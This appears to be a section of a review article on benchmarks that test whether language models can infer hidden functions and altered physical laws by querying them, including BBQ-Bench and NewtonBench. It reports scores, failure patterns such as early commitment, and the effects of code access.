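The absolute value puts a bend in the line at d = 0.0411. Below that point, log10 N falls by 14.0 for each unit of d, and above it by 5.1. The formula predicts a lifetime of about 2,470 cycles for a cell with no drop, about 650 for one at the bend, and about 330 for one with a drop of 0.1. On 40 cells not used in the search, the typical error was about 20% of the lifetime. Xie and colleagues interpret the bend as the boundary between mild and severe early wear. That is plausible, but the bend could also come from approximating a smooth curve with two straight lines, and the fit alone isn't enough to tell which.

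## Hidden functions with no scientific story: BBQ-Bench and related experiments

The equations in LSR-Transform are familiar physics even without variable names. When a function belongs to no science, a model has no particular formula to expect. Wu, Zhang and Zhang collected 20 such functions in BBQ-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can learn to predict a function by querying it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 92.5% of the tasks. The models that failed had often settled on a wrong idea early and then chosen queries that could not show it was wrong.

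### The functions and the rules

Ten of the functions take numbers. One checks whether x is prime, another whether x is greater than 58, and others compute 3a − 10b + 5c or the sum of a number's digits. The other ten take strings of letters. One of these checks whether a string contains "ab", and another counts the letters that come later in the alphabet than all their neighbours. Each round has three steps:

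1. The model submits a batch of queries, larger for harder tasks, and sees the outputs.
2. It writes its observations, hypotheses and plans on a scratchpad of at most 300 words. Only the scratchpad and the record of past queries carry over to the next round.
3. It predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs. If every prediction is right, it has solved the task. Otherwise a new round begins, up to a limit of 30 rounds for numbers and 20 for strings.

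The model may run Python once per step. For some tasks it also gets a few sample pairs at the start, since random queries would rarely be informative. The score is the share of tasks solved, so BBQ-Bench tests exact prediction and doesn't require the model to give a formula.

Wu and colleagues ran ten models from 2025, between two and eight times each. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74 of 80 tasks (92.5%) across four runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came second. Gemini 3 Pro also needed half as many queries as the next best model to solve 60% of the tasks. The string tasks were harder overall and produced larger differences between models.

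The human baseline comes from 12 first-year undergraduates at MIT. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both beat them, and among the leading companies' frontier models, only Anthropic's Claude models scored lower than the students. The comparison somewhat favours the models because they were shown test inputs, which can reveal the rule, whereas the students wrote the rule down in words. On the "ab" task, GPT-5.1's leading hypothesis was about repeated letters. It switched to the correct rule after seeing the test inputs, many of which contained "ab".

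### A cubic in four queries

One hidden function is 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3. Gemini 3 Pro solved it in four queries, the fewest that can fix the four coefficients of a general cubic. The inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are enough to show how:

| Input x | Output | Difference from the previous output | Change in that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | | |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | |
| 2 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| 3 | 90 | 71 | 54 |

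A cubic function has the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d. The output at 0 is d, so d = 3. The last column rises by 36, and that rise equals 6a, so a = 6. The first entry in the last column, 18, equals 6a + 2b, so b = −9. The first difference, −1, equals a + b + c, so c = 2.

As with the four gravity queries, a perfect fit to four outputs doesn't confirm the assumed form, and testing it would take a fifth query. BBQ-Bench's rules give a model little reason to make one, since a wrong set of predictions uses up only a round.

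For the rule "greater than 58", Gemini 3 Pro inferred that the output switches only once as x rises, then halved the remaining range with each query. Seven queries are enough to find a threshold known to be a whole number between 0 and 100.

### Early commitment

After reading transcripts, Wu and colleagues concluded that a likely cause of failure was settling on a hypothesis before the queries had ruled out the alternatives. Successful models considered a wide set of hypotheses for longer and tried more varied inputs.

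Their clearest example is a string task in which the letter that comes first in the alphabet moves forward one place, the next letter two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order, and concluded that the leftmost letter moves one place, the second two places, and so on. The table compares the two rules on illustrative strings.

| Query | Output of the hidden function | Prediction of GPT-4.1's rule |
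|---|---|---|
| abc | bdf | bdf |
| acegi | behkn | behkn |
| cba | fdb | ddd |
| zyxw | dbzx | aaaa |

The two rules always agree on sorted strings, so querying only sorted strings could not reveal the mistake. GPT-4.1 first tried an unsorted string on its 19th query. The output contradicted its rule, but the model did not detect the contradiction and kept the rule to the end.

Stronger models made similar mistakes. On the task of counting letters that exceed their neighbours, GPT-5.1 concluded early that only the pattern of equal letters mattered, so it queried strings made mostly of a's and b's. After 100 queries, its main clue was whether the string contained "ab". That clue is partly right for strings of only a's and b's, because a b that exceeds its neighbours must follow an a unless it opens the string. The pattern resulted from the narrow choice of inputs and fails for other letters.

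More data can also make a model worse at finding the rule. On the letter-shifting task, GPT-4.1 found the rule from the sample pairs alone in 13 of 200 attempts, or 6.5%. In ten trials with queries, it succeeded in only 4 of 182 rounds. Wu and colleagues suspected that bad notes were carrying over, so they removed the scratchpad and ran ten more trials. One succeeded from the samples alone, and the other nine failed after about 24 rounds each, for a total of one success in 219 rounds. If GPT-4.1 had kept its initial 6.5% chance in every round, about four in five trials of that length would have succeeded. The accumulated queries seem to have interfered with its search for the rule, though this is one model on one task.

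### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason found much the same behaviour in people in 1960, in an experiment summarised in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). Wason told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other triples, heard whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. Many people suspect something like "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. They hear that it fits, as every triple of that kind does, because the actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

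Six participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. The six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 among the others. Psychologists call the preference for tests that agree with one's guess confirmation bias.

A later analysis by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha complicates this reading. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) explains that the right kind of test depends on how the guess relates to the rule. If the guess is too narrow, as in Wason's task, only a triple that doesn't fit the guess can show the error. But a triple that fits the guess can refute it if the guess is too broad. For example, someone who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers going up by two" will learn of the mistake by testing 1, 2, 3. Testing only triples that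 fit the guess is a poor strategy in Wason's task because Wason chose a broad rule and a misleadingly specific example.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 language-model configurations a version of the task with varied rules and 45 turns. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Configurations that made more contradicting tests tended to succeed more often. The researchers also tried two prompts that psychologists had designed for people. One was a request for a triple opposite to the last in some respect, and the other was a request for two complementary rules instead of one. Together they raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six configurations that reason at length before answering. Among the other five, the request for two rules lowered average success.

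Confirmation bias doesn't explain all the differences, however. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14, but its success rate rose from 33% to 41% because it drew better conclusions from a seemingly worse set of tests.

Models have probably also read about the 2-4-6 task in training, so Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with categories. A model might see three vertebrates and have to work out that the rule is "animal". GPT-5.2-Chat scored 75%, the best of 12 models. The models that relied most on testing things that fit their current guess did worst, but the design partly guarantees this, since the examples they are shown always suggest a guess narrower than the rule.

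The comparison with Wason's participants holds for the general habit of choosing tests that a favoured guess will survive, but it is looser for hidden functions. Wason's participants got only a yes or a no for each triple, whereas a guess about a function predicts a specific output for every input, so any query can in principle refute it. GPT-4.1 could have tried "cba", expecting "ddd", and learned that its rule was wrong. It needed an input for which rival rules predict different outputs, whether or not it expected its own rule to pass.

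### Chosen data against received data

In BBQ-Bench the model always picks the inputs, so the results can't show whether picking them helps. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested this on three types of black box, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- The 100 programs turn a list of whole numbers into an output, for example by returning the third item.
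- The 46 formal languages are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. The model can ask whether a string belongs to the set.
- The equation, from economics, values a basket of goods at U = (Σ ai·xi^r)^(1/r), where xi is the amount of each good. The model has to find the weights ai and the exponent r by learning which of two baskets has the higher value.

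In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples. Geng and colleagues compared it with Bayesian algorithms, which give every hypothesis in a defined family a starting probability, usually higher for simpler ones, and adjust it according to how well the hypothesis explains each new example. GPT-4o did better at first on programs and formal languages, probably because of its background knowledge. It stopped improving at about ten examples, while the Bayesian algorithms kept improving on all three types.

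Each Bayesian program searched a family of hypotheses known to contain the answer. That advantage could explain why the programs ended up ahead, but not why 90 more examples helped GPT-4o so little.

In the active condition, GPT-4o started with ten random examples and then chose up to 50 queries itself. Here, it kept improving on all three types as the data grew. This may be because its queries produced better data, or because testing its own hypotheses improved its reasoning.

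To separate the two explanations, Geng and colleagues used a control from research on human learning, in which one learner receives the data that another has chosen. They gave a fresh copy of GPT-4o a list of the original's queries and the resulting outputs. The copy did worse than the original on all three types. Llama-3.3-70B also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. The Bayesian programs did not consistently learn more from GPT-4o's queries than from random examples, so the queries were not especially informative in themselves.

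Better data therefore can't explain the whole gain. But the control does not isolate the effect of testing a hypothesis, because the original model also wrote an analysis after every five queries, which the copy did not see. When GPT-4o made queries without writing these analyses, its score fell from 50.8 to 43.4 out of 100 on programs and from 34.7 to 24.1 on formal languages. Some of the benefit of making queries may come from stopping to think several times instead of once.

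There was no such gain on a fourth type of black box, a board game with hidden winning conditions. For each query, the model had to set up a position and choose a move, and it could also predict the result. Geng and colleagues suggest that doing all this made it too hard for the model to also design a useful test.

### Overcomplication and overlooking

Geng and colleagues also examined 20 failures each on programs, formal languages and the equation, all from the passive condition, and found two main patterns. In overcomplication, the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly complex rule. In overlooking, it uses too little of the data and gives a vague or poorly supported answer. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on programs, and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on the equation. On formal languages, 8 failures were overcomplication and 11 were overlooking.

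One hidden program returned the third item in a list. GPT-4o answered that the program sorted the list and then returned the third item. The first example in GPT-4o's data was the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, with an output of 5, but sorting the list first would give 51.

In one case of overlooking, the true weights in the economic equation were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with an exponent of 0.4. GPT-4o proposed 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with an exponent of 0.5, and described them as the result of fitting the data. With those values, the equation gives the wrong basket for the first comparison on GPT-4o's list.

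In both examples, the model could have found its mistake by checking its answer against one line of data. Queries can force such a check. On a language whose strings have n A's, n B's and 2n C's, GPT-4o first guessed that the number of each letter could vary freely. It tested ABCCCC, which fitted that guess. The black box rejected the string, and GPT-4o went on to find the exact rule. Klayman and Ha found that testing a case that fits a guess can refute the guess when it is too broad, as this one was.

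### Whether models adapt their queries

A model benefits most from choosing its own inputs when it uses each output to pick the next one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, found little sign that models do this. Their benchmark has 96 black boxes of six types, including algorithms, logic circuits, ciphers and opponents in games. The model explores for 10 or 20 turns, then must predict outputs or, in some tasks, solve a puzzle or beat the opponent. The best of 19 models, OpenAI's o3, scored over 70% on most easy black boxes and around 40% on most hard ones.

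For circuits and ciphers, Yin and colleagues also ran a version that withheld every output until the last query. A model that adapts its queries to earlier outputs should do worse under this rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini scored almost the same either way.

The transcripts show how fixed the models' choices of queries were. On a circuit with eight inputs, each set to 0 or 1, o4-mini began with all zeros and then mostly switched on one input at a time. Only one of its ten queries had two inputs on. On a cipher that rearranges the letters of a message, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent four of its ten queries on single letters, which can't be rearranged. Both models then got every test question wrong.

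Yin and colleagues call o4-mini's approach inefficient, but it closely follows the strategy they recommend for shallow circuits, which is to try all zeros and then each input alone. This strategy fails on circuits where inputs combine. For example, it can't distinguish OR from XOR ("one or the other but not both"), because their outputs differ only when both inputs are 1. The same gap in testing hid the difference between the product and the sum of the masses in the altered gravity law.

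They also calculate the minimum number of queries needed. A circuit with four inputs and eight gates has up to about 10¹² possible designs. Each query reveals the output of all eight gates, so it has at most 2⁸ = 256 possible answers. Four queries can distinguish at most 256⁴, or about 4 billion, designs, and five can distinguish at most about 1.1 × 10¹². The worst case therefore requires at least five queries, and real circuits may need more.

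The experiment with withheld outputs is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a fixed plan can work well on simple circuits, where adapting queries to earlier outputs adds little. The results also seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o did better when it could interact with the black box. This is possibly because the three models here reason at length before they answer, so they can wait until the end to do the analysis that GPT-4o did between queries. An algorithm can also choose good queries for the model. Chan and Cotterell (2026) used this approach in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* and raised accuracy on hidden Python functions by up to 22 percentage points.

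### When better queries are not enough

Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, tested models on 174 equations that combined three to five variables using the four basic operations, such as A + B/C. The variables had no meaning. The models could not run code, and access to code can change how much a model explores. For an equation with n variables, a model could make 1 + 6n queries, or 19 for three variables. Without guidance, Llama-3.3-70B did best, finding 42 equations (24.1%) after seeing one worked example. With three worked examples, it found 34.5% of the equations with three variables and 10.3% of those with five.

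The models explored badly. Without worked examples, only 21.6% of their queries changed one variable at a time, and the rest changed several at once or repeated an earlier query. Knežević and colleagues also saw models commit early to hypotheses, which they repeated or adjusted slightly when new data required a different one.

The researchers then guided the models with techniques from science teaching. They prompted the models to change one variable at a time and analyse each result, and used a checker to report whether each hypothesis was correct. The share of queries that changed a single variable rose to 91.6%. Without worked examples, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate nearly doubled, from 12.6% to 24.7%. The best result in any guided condition was 28.7%.

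Another test suggests that the gain was limited because the models often failed to find a simple formula even from orderly measurements. Knežević and colleagues supplied measurements in which one variable changed at a time, so the models didn't have to choose any queries. Compared with when the models chose their own queries, success without worked examples stayed at 14.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, rose from 4.6% to 10.3% for Qwen2.5-32B and fell from 21.8% to 16.7% for GPT-4o. These models all date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, especially with code to test each candidate formula.

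## NewtonBench: physical laws altered so that memory fails

NewtonBench prevents recall by altering physical laws, whereas BBQ-Bench uses functions that belong to no science. An agent studying gravity in NewtonBench still chooses masses and distances and measures a force, but the force follows a formula that isn't in textbooks. When GPT-4.1 had to guess one of these laws without any data, it proposed m1·m2/r³, but the hidden law was (m1·m2)²/r^1.5.

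Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025. GPT-5 did best, recovering 75.9% of the laws overall but only 40.3% on the hardest tasks. The stronger models did slightly worse when they could run code.

### Altering twelve laws

The benchmark starts from 12 known laws. They cover gravitation, the forces between electric charges and between current-carrying wires, heat conduction, refraction, radioactive decay, damped oscillation, polarised light, the speed of sound, springs, the heat needed to warm a body, and the Bose-Einstein distribution, which gives the average number of photons at a given frequency and temperature.

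To alter a law, Zheng and colleagues mutated its expression tree, by swapping one operation for another or changing a number such as an exponent. One or two mutations make an easy law, one or two more turn that into a medium law, and another one or two make a hard law. Each of the 12 laws has three such chains, which gives 108 altered laws. These are four of the chains, with C, k, k1, k2 and k3 as hidden constants:

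| Original | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity: C·m1·m2/r² | C·m1·m2/r^1.5 | C·(m1·m2)²/r^1.5 | C·(m1 + m2)²/r^1.5 |
| Charges: k·q1·q2/r² | k·q1³·q2/r² | k·q1³·q2²/r^2.5 | k·q1³·q2²/r^e |
| Refraction: arcsin(n1·sin θ/n2) | arccos(n1·sin θ/n2) | arccos(n1·cos θ/n2) | arccos(n1²·cos θ/n2) |
| Spring: k·x | 2k1·x² | 2k1·x² + k2·x | 2k1·x² + k2·x + k3/√x |

The exponent e in the second row is the number 2.718..., which appears in several of the hard laws. Three of the researchers, who have physics olympiad backgrounds, chose the mutations by hand. They added no new variables, and no mutation could simplify a law or undo the previous change.

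Changing an exponent normally makes the units on the two sides of an equation differ, so Zheng and colleagues gave the hidden constant whatever units make them match. An agent doesn't know the constant's units, so it can't use units to find the exponents.

Many of the altered laws are still single products of powers, like the altered gravity law. These make up 21 of the 36 easy laws, 16 of the medium laws and 10 of the hard ones, and an agent can solve them by doubling one input at a time and taking logarithms. This method fails on the hard spring law, even though it has only one input. If all three of its constants are 1, the force is 4 at x = 1, 10.7 at x = 2 and 36.5 at x = 4, so the first doubling gives an exponent of 1.42 and the second gives 1.77. The agent has to realise that the law is a sum and work out how many terms it has.

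Some of the laws are also physically absurd. In one, the heat needed to warm a body is c/(m·ΔT^2.5), which becomes infinite as the temperature change ΔT shrinks to zero. Zheng and colleagues grouped all 108 laws by how badly they violate ordinary physical principles. If models relied heavily on physical plausibility, they should do worse on the absurd laws. Without code, the models solved 61% of the tasks with easy laws in the most absurd group and 53% in the most plausible group. For hard laws, they solved 15% in the most absurd group and 22% in the most plausible. The groups contain different formulas, so the comparison is rough, but plausibility doesn't seem to have helped much.

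### A law inside a larger system

Each altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the bare-equation setting, the agent measures the law's output directly. In the simple-system and complex-system settings, the law is one step in a simulated experiment, and the agent sees only the experiment's final output. The prompt gives the agent the other equations involved, which average 1.75 for a simple system and 2.42 for a complex one.

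The simple system for the speed of sound is a gas chamber with a wall at distance d. The simulation sends a pulse to the wall and returns the time t until the echo arrives. The agent can set d, the temperature T, the gas's molar mass M and its adiabatic index γ, a number that describes how the gas responds to compression. Given t = 2d/v, the agent has to find how the speed v depends on γ, T and M.

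In reality, v = √(γ·R·T/M). One of the easy laws squares the temperature:

v = √(γ·R·T²/M)

Suppose R is 0.04 and the agent keeps d at 100. Four queries would give these results:

| γ | T | M | Echo time t | Speed 2d/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.707 | 283 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.414 | 141 |

The agent first has to convert each time to a speed, as in the last column. Doubling γ, T or M on its own then multiplies the speed by 1.414, 2 or 0.707 respectively, so the exponents are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The law is v = K·√γ·T/√M, and the first row gives K = 0.2, the square root of R. An agent that forgot to convert the times would get the wrong sign on every exponent. One that expected the textbook law might overlook the changed exponent of T, since the speed rises with temperature in both versions.

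Here the agent can undo the extra equation with one division. The proof that every NewtonBench task is solvable assumes that the agent can calculate backwards like this from the final output to the law's own value, and that it can set the law's inputs freely. In other systems the backward calculation is longer. One of the heat tasks returns three power readings, and the agent must add them up, multiply by a time that depends on two of the inputs, and correct for a 20% loss to get a single value of the heat. A mistake in any of these steps distorts every exponent the agent calculates afterwards.

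### Rounds, submissions and scores

On each turn, the agent can either submit up to 20 queries or give its final answer, and it has ten rounds. If an input makes the calculation impossible, for example by requiring the arcsine of a number above 1, the query returns an error value. In the prompt, Zheng and colleagues warn the agent that the laws may differ from those of our universe and recommend trying a wide range of inputs. The final answer is a short Python function with the constants written into it. In a second version of the benchmark, the agent can also use a turn to run Python code. Zheng and colleagues ran every model four times in each version.

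The main score is symbolic accuracy, as judged by a language model. GPT-4.1, with worked examples in its prompt, agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 pairs, or all but two. One of the two mistakes was to accept a base-10 logarithm in place of a natural one. These differ only by a constant factor, so accepting it was arguably correct under the benchmark's own rule on constants. Without the worked examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 93.3% of pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed on only 83.3%.

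The second score is the logarithmic numerical error, calculated on 5,000 test inputs. GPT-5 averaged 0.25 without code, which means that for large outputs its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.3. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.3, or a factor of about 75.

The error is less informative for laws with small outputs. In one family derived from the Bose-Einstein distribution, the output lies between 0 and 0.5, so a formula that always returned zero would have an error of at most 0.41. GPT-5's error rounded to 0.0 on all the bare Bose-Einstein laws, yet the judge accepted only a third of its answers on the easy ones.

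### Results in 2025

The table gives symbolic accuracy, in per cent, for some of the models without code. The bottom three rows show newer models from a later study.

| Model | Bare, easy | Bare, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 4.9 | 53.1 |
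| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (2026) | 94.4 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 86.1 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 3.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | 78.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |

The reasoning models in the table score similarly on bare easy laws, but their scores diverge as the law and the system become more complicated. GPT-5's success rate barely fell when only the law got harder, but it fell by more than half when the system did too. Every 2025 model except GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 6% on the hardest tasks.

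The three models that don't reason at length before answering (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3) all scored below 10% overall. They weren't short of data, since GPT-4.1 averaged 81 queries per task and GPT-5 averaged 29. The difference was in how much the models reasoned about the results. GPT-5 used about 7,400 tokens on an easy law presented on its own and 36,000 on a hard law in a complex system, while GPT-4.1 used 2,500 and 3,400.

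In one failure, GPT-4.1 had to recover the altered gravity law with r^1.5. It measured the force at distances of 4, 8, 16 and 32 with both masses set to 2. The force was 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8. The ratio is 0.354, or 2^−1.5, so one division and a logarithm would have given the exponent. GPT-4.1 instead submitted Newton's inverse-square law, which predicts half the measured force at distance 4. It had chosen good queries but relied on the law it knew from its training text instead of working out the exponent from the results.

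On the bare equations, PySR, the genetic-programming package, recovered fewer structures than any of the reasoning models, but its numerical errors were comparable to theirs. *LLM-AutoSciLab* reports a similar gap between numerical and symbolic accuracy on NewtonBench, where PySR matched 74.5% of the laws numerically and found the right structure for 24.1%.

### Newer models, and how their runs fail

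Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the three 2026 scores in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They ran each model in ReAct, a loop of reasoning and acting, with no further help. Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025.

All three are small or fast models. No scores seem to have been published for the largest models of 2026, so GPT-5's 75.9% is the highest known result for an unaided model. The new flagships would probably do better if a small model can now match a flagship from the year before.

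Comparisons between the two studies are only approximate, because Yu and colleagues ran the models in their own interaction loop. Gemini 3.7 Flash also scored puzzlingly low, 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash and below Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the same study's chemistry tasks, it beat Flash-Lite by 87.7% to 64.2%. Its NewtonBench result may therefore depend on some setting, such as how long it could reason, rather than a general weakness at finding laws.

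Yu and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in 243 of Flash-Lite's runs, including successful ones. The most common mistake, found in 25.1% of runs, was making a claim that the model's own data did not support, for example by misreading a result. In 16.9% the model explored too few hypotheses. In another 15.7% it kept its formula after noticing that a measurement contradicted it.

Their system, EpiCompass, tries to prevent these mistakes by recording every formula the model has considered and checking each one against all the measurements so far. The model drafts four candidates whenever it proposes a formula, and reviews the whole record before its final answer. EpiCompass raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 46.6% to 60.9% and Muse-Glimmer's from 66.5% to 72.1%. Flash-Lite kept a contradicted formula in 9.5% of its runs, down from 15.7%, but explored too narrowly in 14.8%, down only from 16.9%.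 So it seems easier to make a model drop formulas that its data contradict than to make it think of new ones.

Gains from outside help can be much larger. *LLM-AutoSciLab* raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 6.5% to 67.6% by adding software that plans the queries and fits the formulas. A model's unaided score is therefore a poor guide to what it can contribute as part of a larger system.

### Easier and harder branches of physics

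Averaged over all models and settings, accuracy ranged from 54% on the speed of sound to 18% on the Bose-Einstein distribution. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models do worse on more abstract subjects. Springs are an exception, since they are familiar from school physics but the models solved only about 20% of these tasks. The paper also gives an average of 35% for springs, but its results for individual models match the lower figure. The low accuracy on springs is more likely due to the form of the laws, since the medium and hard ones are all sums of powers.

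The surrounding system can matter more than the topic. In the bare setting, models averaged 68% on the heat needed to warm a body, one of the easiest topics. The average fell to 40% in the simple system and 3% in the complex one. GPT-5 solved 97% of the bare heat tasks and 25% of the complex ones. None of the 11 models recovered a hard heat law in the complex system, with or without code. The laws alone don't explain this failure, because GPT-5 found 92% of the same hard laws when it could measure the heat directly.

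The difficulty labels aren't always accurate either. On the bare Bose-Einstein laws, GPT-5 solved 33% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 67% of the hard ones.

### A small amount of noise

The measurements in the main experiments are exact. Zheng and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini with random errors added to the outputs, at four levels from 0.0001 to 0.1. Even the lowest level reduced symbolic accuracy by 12 to 16%. Accuracy kept falling as the noise grew, while the numerical error stayed fairly stable. The effect of noise on accuracy was the same whether or not the model could run code.

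The loss at the lowest level is surprisingly large. If the noise is proportional to the output, a level of 0.0001 means an error of about one part in 10,000. An agent that estimates an exponent by doubling an input would then be off by about 0.0002, measuring 1.5002 instead of 1.5, and rounding would give the right answer. At a noise level of 0.01, the error grows to about 0.02, and an agent might well submit 1.52, which the judge would reject.

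For the simplest laws, then, noise of 0.0001 shouldn't hide the answer, but it could when the model has to separate several terms or calculate backwards through a system. The model might also reject a correct formula because it no longer matches the data exactly, or add a term to account for the mismatch.

The wording of the prompt may also contribute. The prompt in the exact condition tells the agent that the data are perfectly accurate, while the prompt in the noisy condition warns of random errors like those of real sensors. This warning might make a model rely less on its measurements even if the noise were negligible. Giving the same warning with exact data would show how much of the first drop comes from the wording. The experiment shows that one 2025 model was fragile, but it doesn't identify the cause.

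### Whether code hurts stronger models

Being able to run Python improved the results of only the weaker models, even though it lets an agent fit exponents and check formulas without doing the arithmetic itself. The table shows overall symbolic accuracy and the average number of queries per task.

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Change in points | Queries without code | Queries with code |
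|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | +9.6 | 37 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | +13.1 | 81 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | +4.4 | 18 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | +2.9 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | +2.8 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | −6.0 | 20 | 13 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | −2.7 | 18 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | −9.7 | 23 | 14 |
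| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 | 21 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | −1.7 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | −2.6 | 29 | 25 |

Every model below 40% improved with code, and every model above 40% got worse. But the two best models lost little, and the largest losses were in the middle of the table. Based on the variation across the four runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss is nearly ten standard errors and clearly real, while GPT-5's is about two and could be partly chance. All six stronger models got worse, which is unlikely to be pure chance, but the claim that code hurts stronger models fits Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini much better than it fits GPT-5.

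GPT-4.1 gives an example of how code helped the weaker models. With code, it solved the same gravity law it had failed on. It divided the measured forces by the inverse-square predictions and got ratios such as 1.414 and 31.6 instead of a constant. Then it tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found that 1.5 fitted best. Mandve and Fernando also found that code helped GPT-4.1 on bare medium laws, where it recovered 4 of 24 without code and 9 of 24 with it.

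To explain the losses, Zheng and colleagues propose that code makes stronger models settle on a formula too early. These models can do the arithmetic without code, so they use code to refine the formula they already have instead of looking for others. GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code calls to fit functions, whereas GPT-4.1 used code mostly for arithmetic.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this explanation with two runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash on a heat task whose hidden law was Q = m·ΔT·c^2.5. Without code, the model divided its heat values by m·ΔT and got about 1, 5.7 and 101,330 for c = 1, 2 and 100. It took logarithms, got an exponent close to 2.5 both times, and confirmed the law with new measurements. With code, it tested the textbook formula m·c·ΔT and found that the measured heat was about 1,015 times too large at c = 100. That number is close to 100^1.5, so taking its logarithm would have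 led to the correct exponent. Instead, the model tried squaring ΔT, then c, and rejected both. It ran out of turns and submitted the textbook formula, which it had rejected at the start. The law in these runs isn't among the 108 that Zheng and colleagues list, so the runs don't show how often the explanation applies.

For broader evidence, Zheng and colleagues counted words in the models' written reasoning. They made one list of words that suggest exploration, including "alternatively", "what if", "perhaps", "but" and "however". A second list, for exploitation, has words such as "confirm", "verify", "calculate", "fit" and "test". The exploration rate is

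100% × exploration words / (exploration words + exploitation words)

When Zheng and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash a single code call, its exploration rate fell by more than five percentage points, to under 77%, and its accuracy also fell. For Qwen3-235B, which does better with code, the rate stayed about the same. They compared only these two models because measuring the rate requires access to a model's full reasoning.

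The rate could fall simply because a model with access to Python is describing its code. Such a model will naturally write sentences like "I will calculate the ratios, fit an exponent and test it". That sentence contains three exploitation words and no exploration words, even if the exponent belongs to a new hypothesis. Zheng and colleagues call the measure a stylistic heuristic and the evidence correlational, "suggestive rather than causal".

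The paper's token counts are more direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 32,100 tokens per task without code and 17,700 with it, while GPT-5's total barely changed, from 19,100 to 18,400. This fits the idea that Flash replaced some of its reasoning with code and GPT-5 did not. That idea doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini did worse with code, since their totals stayed about the same.

Each code call also uses a turn that could have gone to a query. Mandve and Fernando describe the limit as ten actions of any kind, followed by a forced final answer if needed. All 11 models made fewer queries when they could run code. With code, GPT-5 used only 5.3 turns on average, but Flash used 8.5, and about nine on hard laws, so many of Flash's runs must have come close to the limit. Some of its loss may therefore come from running out of turns, as it did in the heat task.

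That can't be the whole explanation either. Zheng and colleagues found that the biggest drop for Flash and GPT-5-mini came with the first permitted code call, which uses only one turn. And GPT-4.1 made 62% fewer queries with code, but its accuracy tripled. The code version also has different instructions, which urge the agent to use Python for any non-trivial mathematics. A model that follows them might use code for steps that it would have done better by reasoning.

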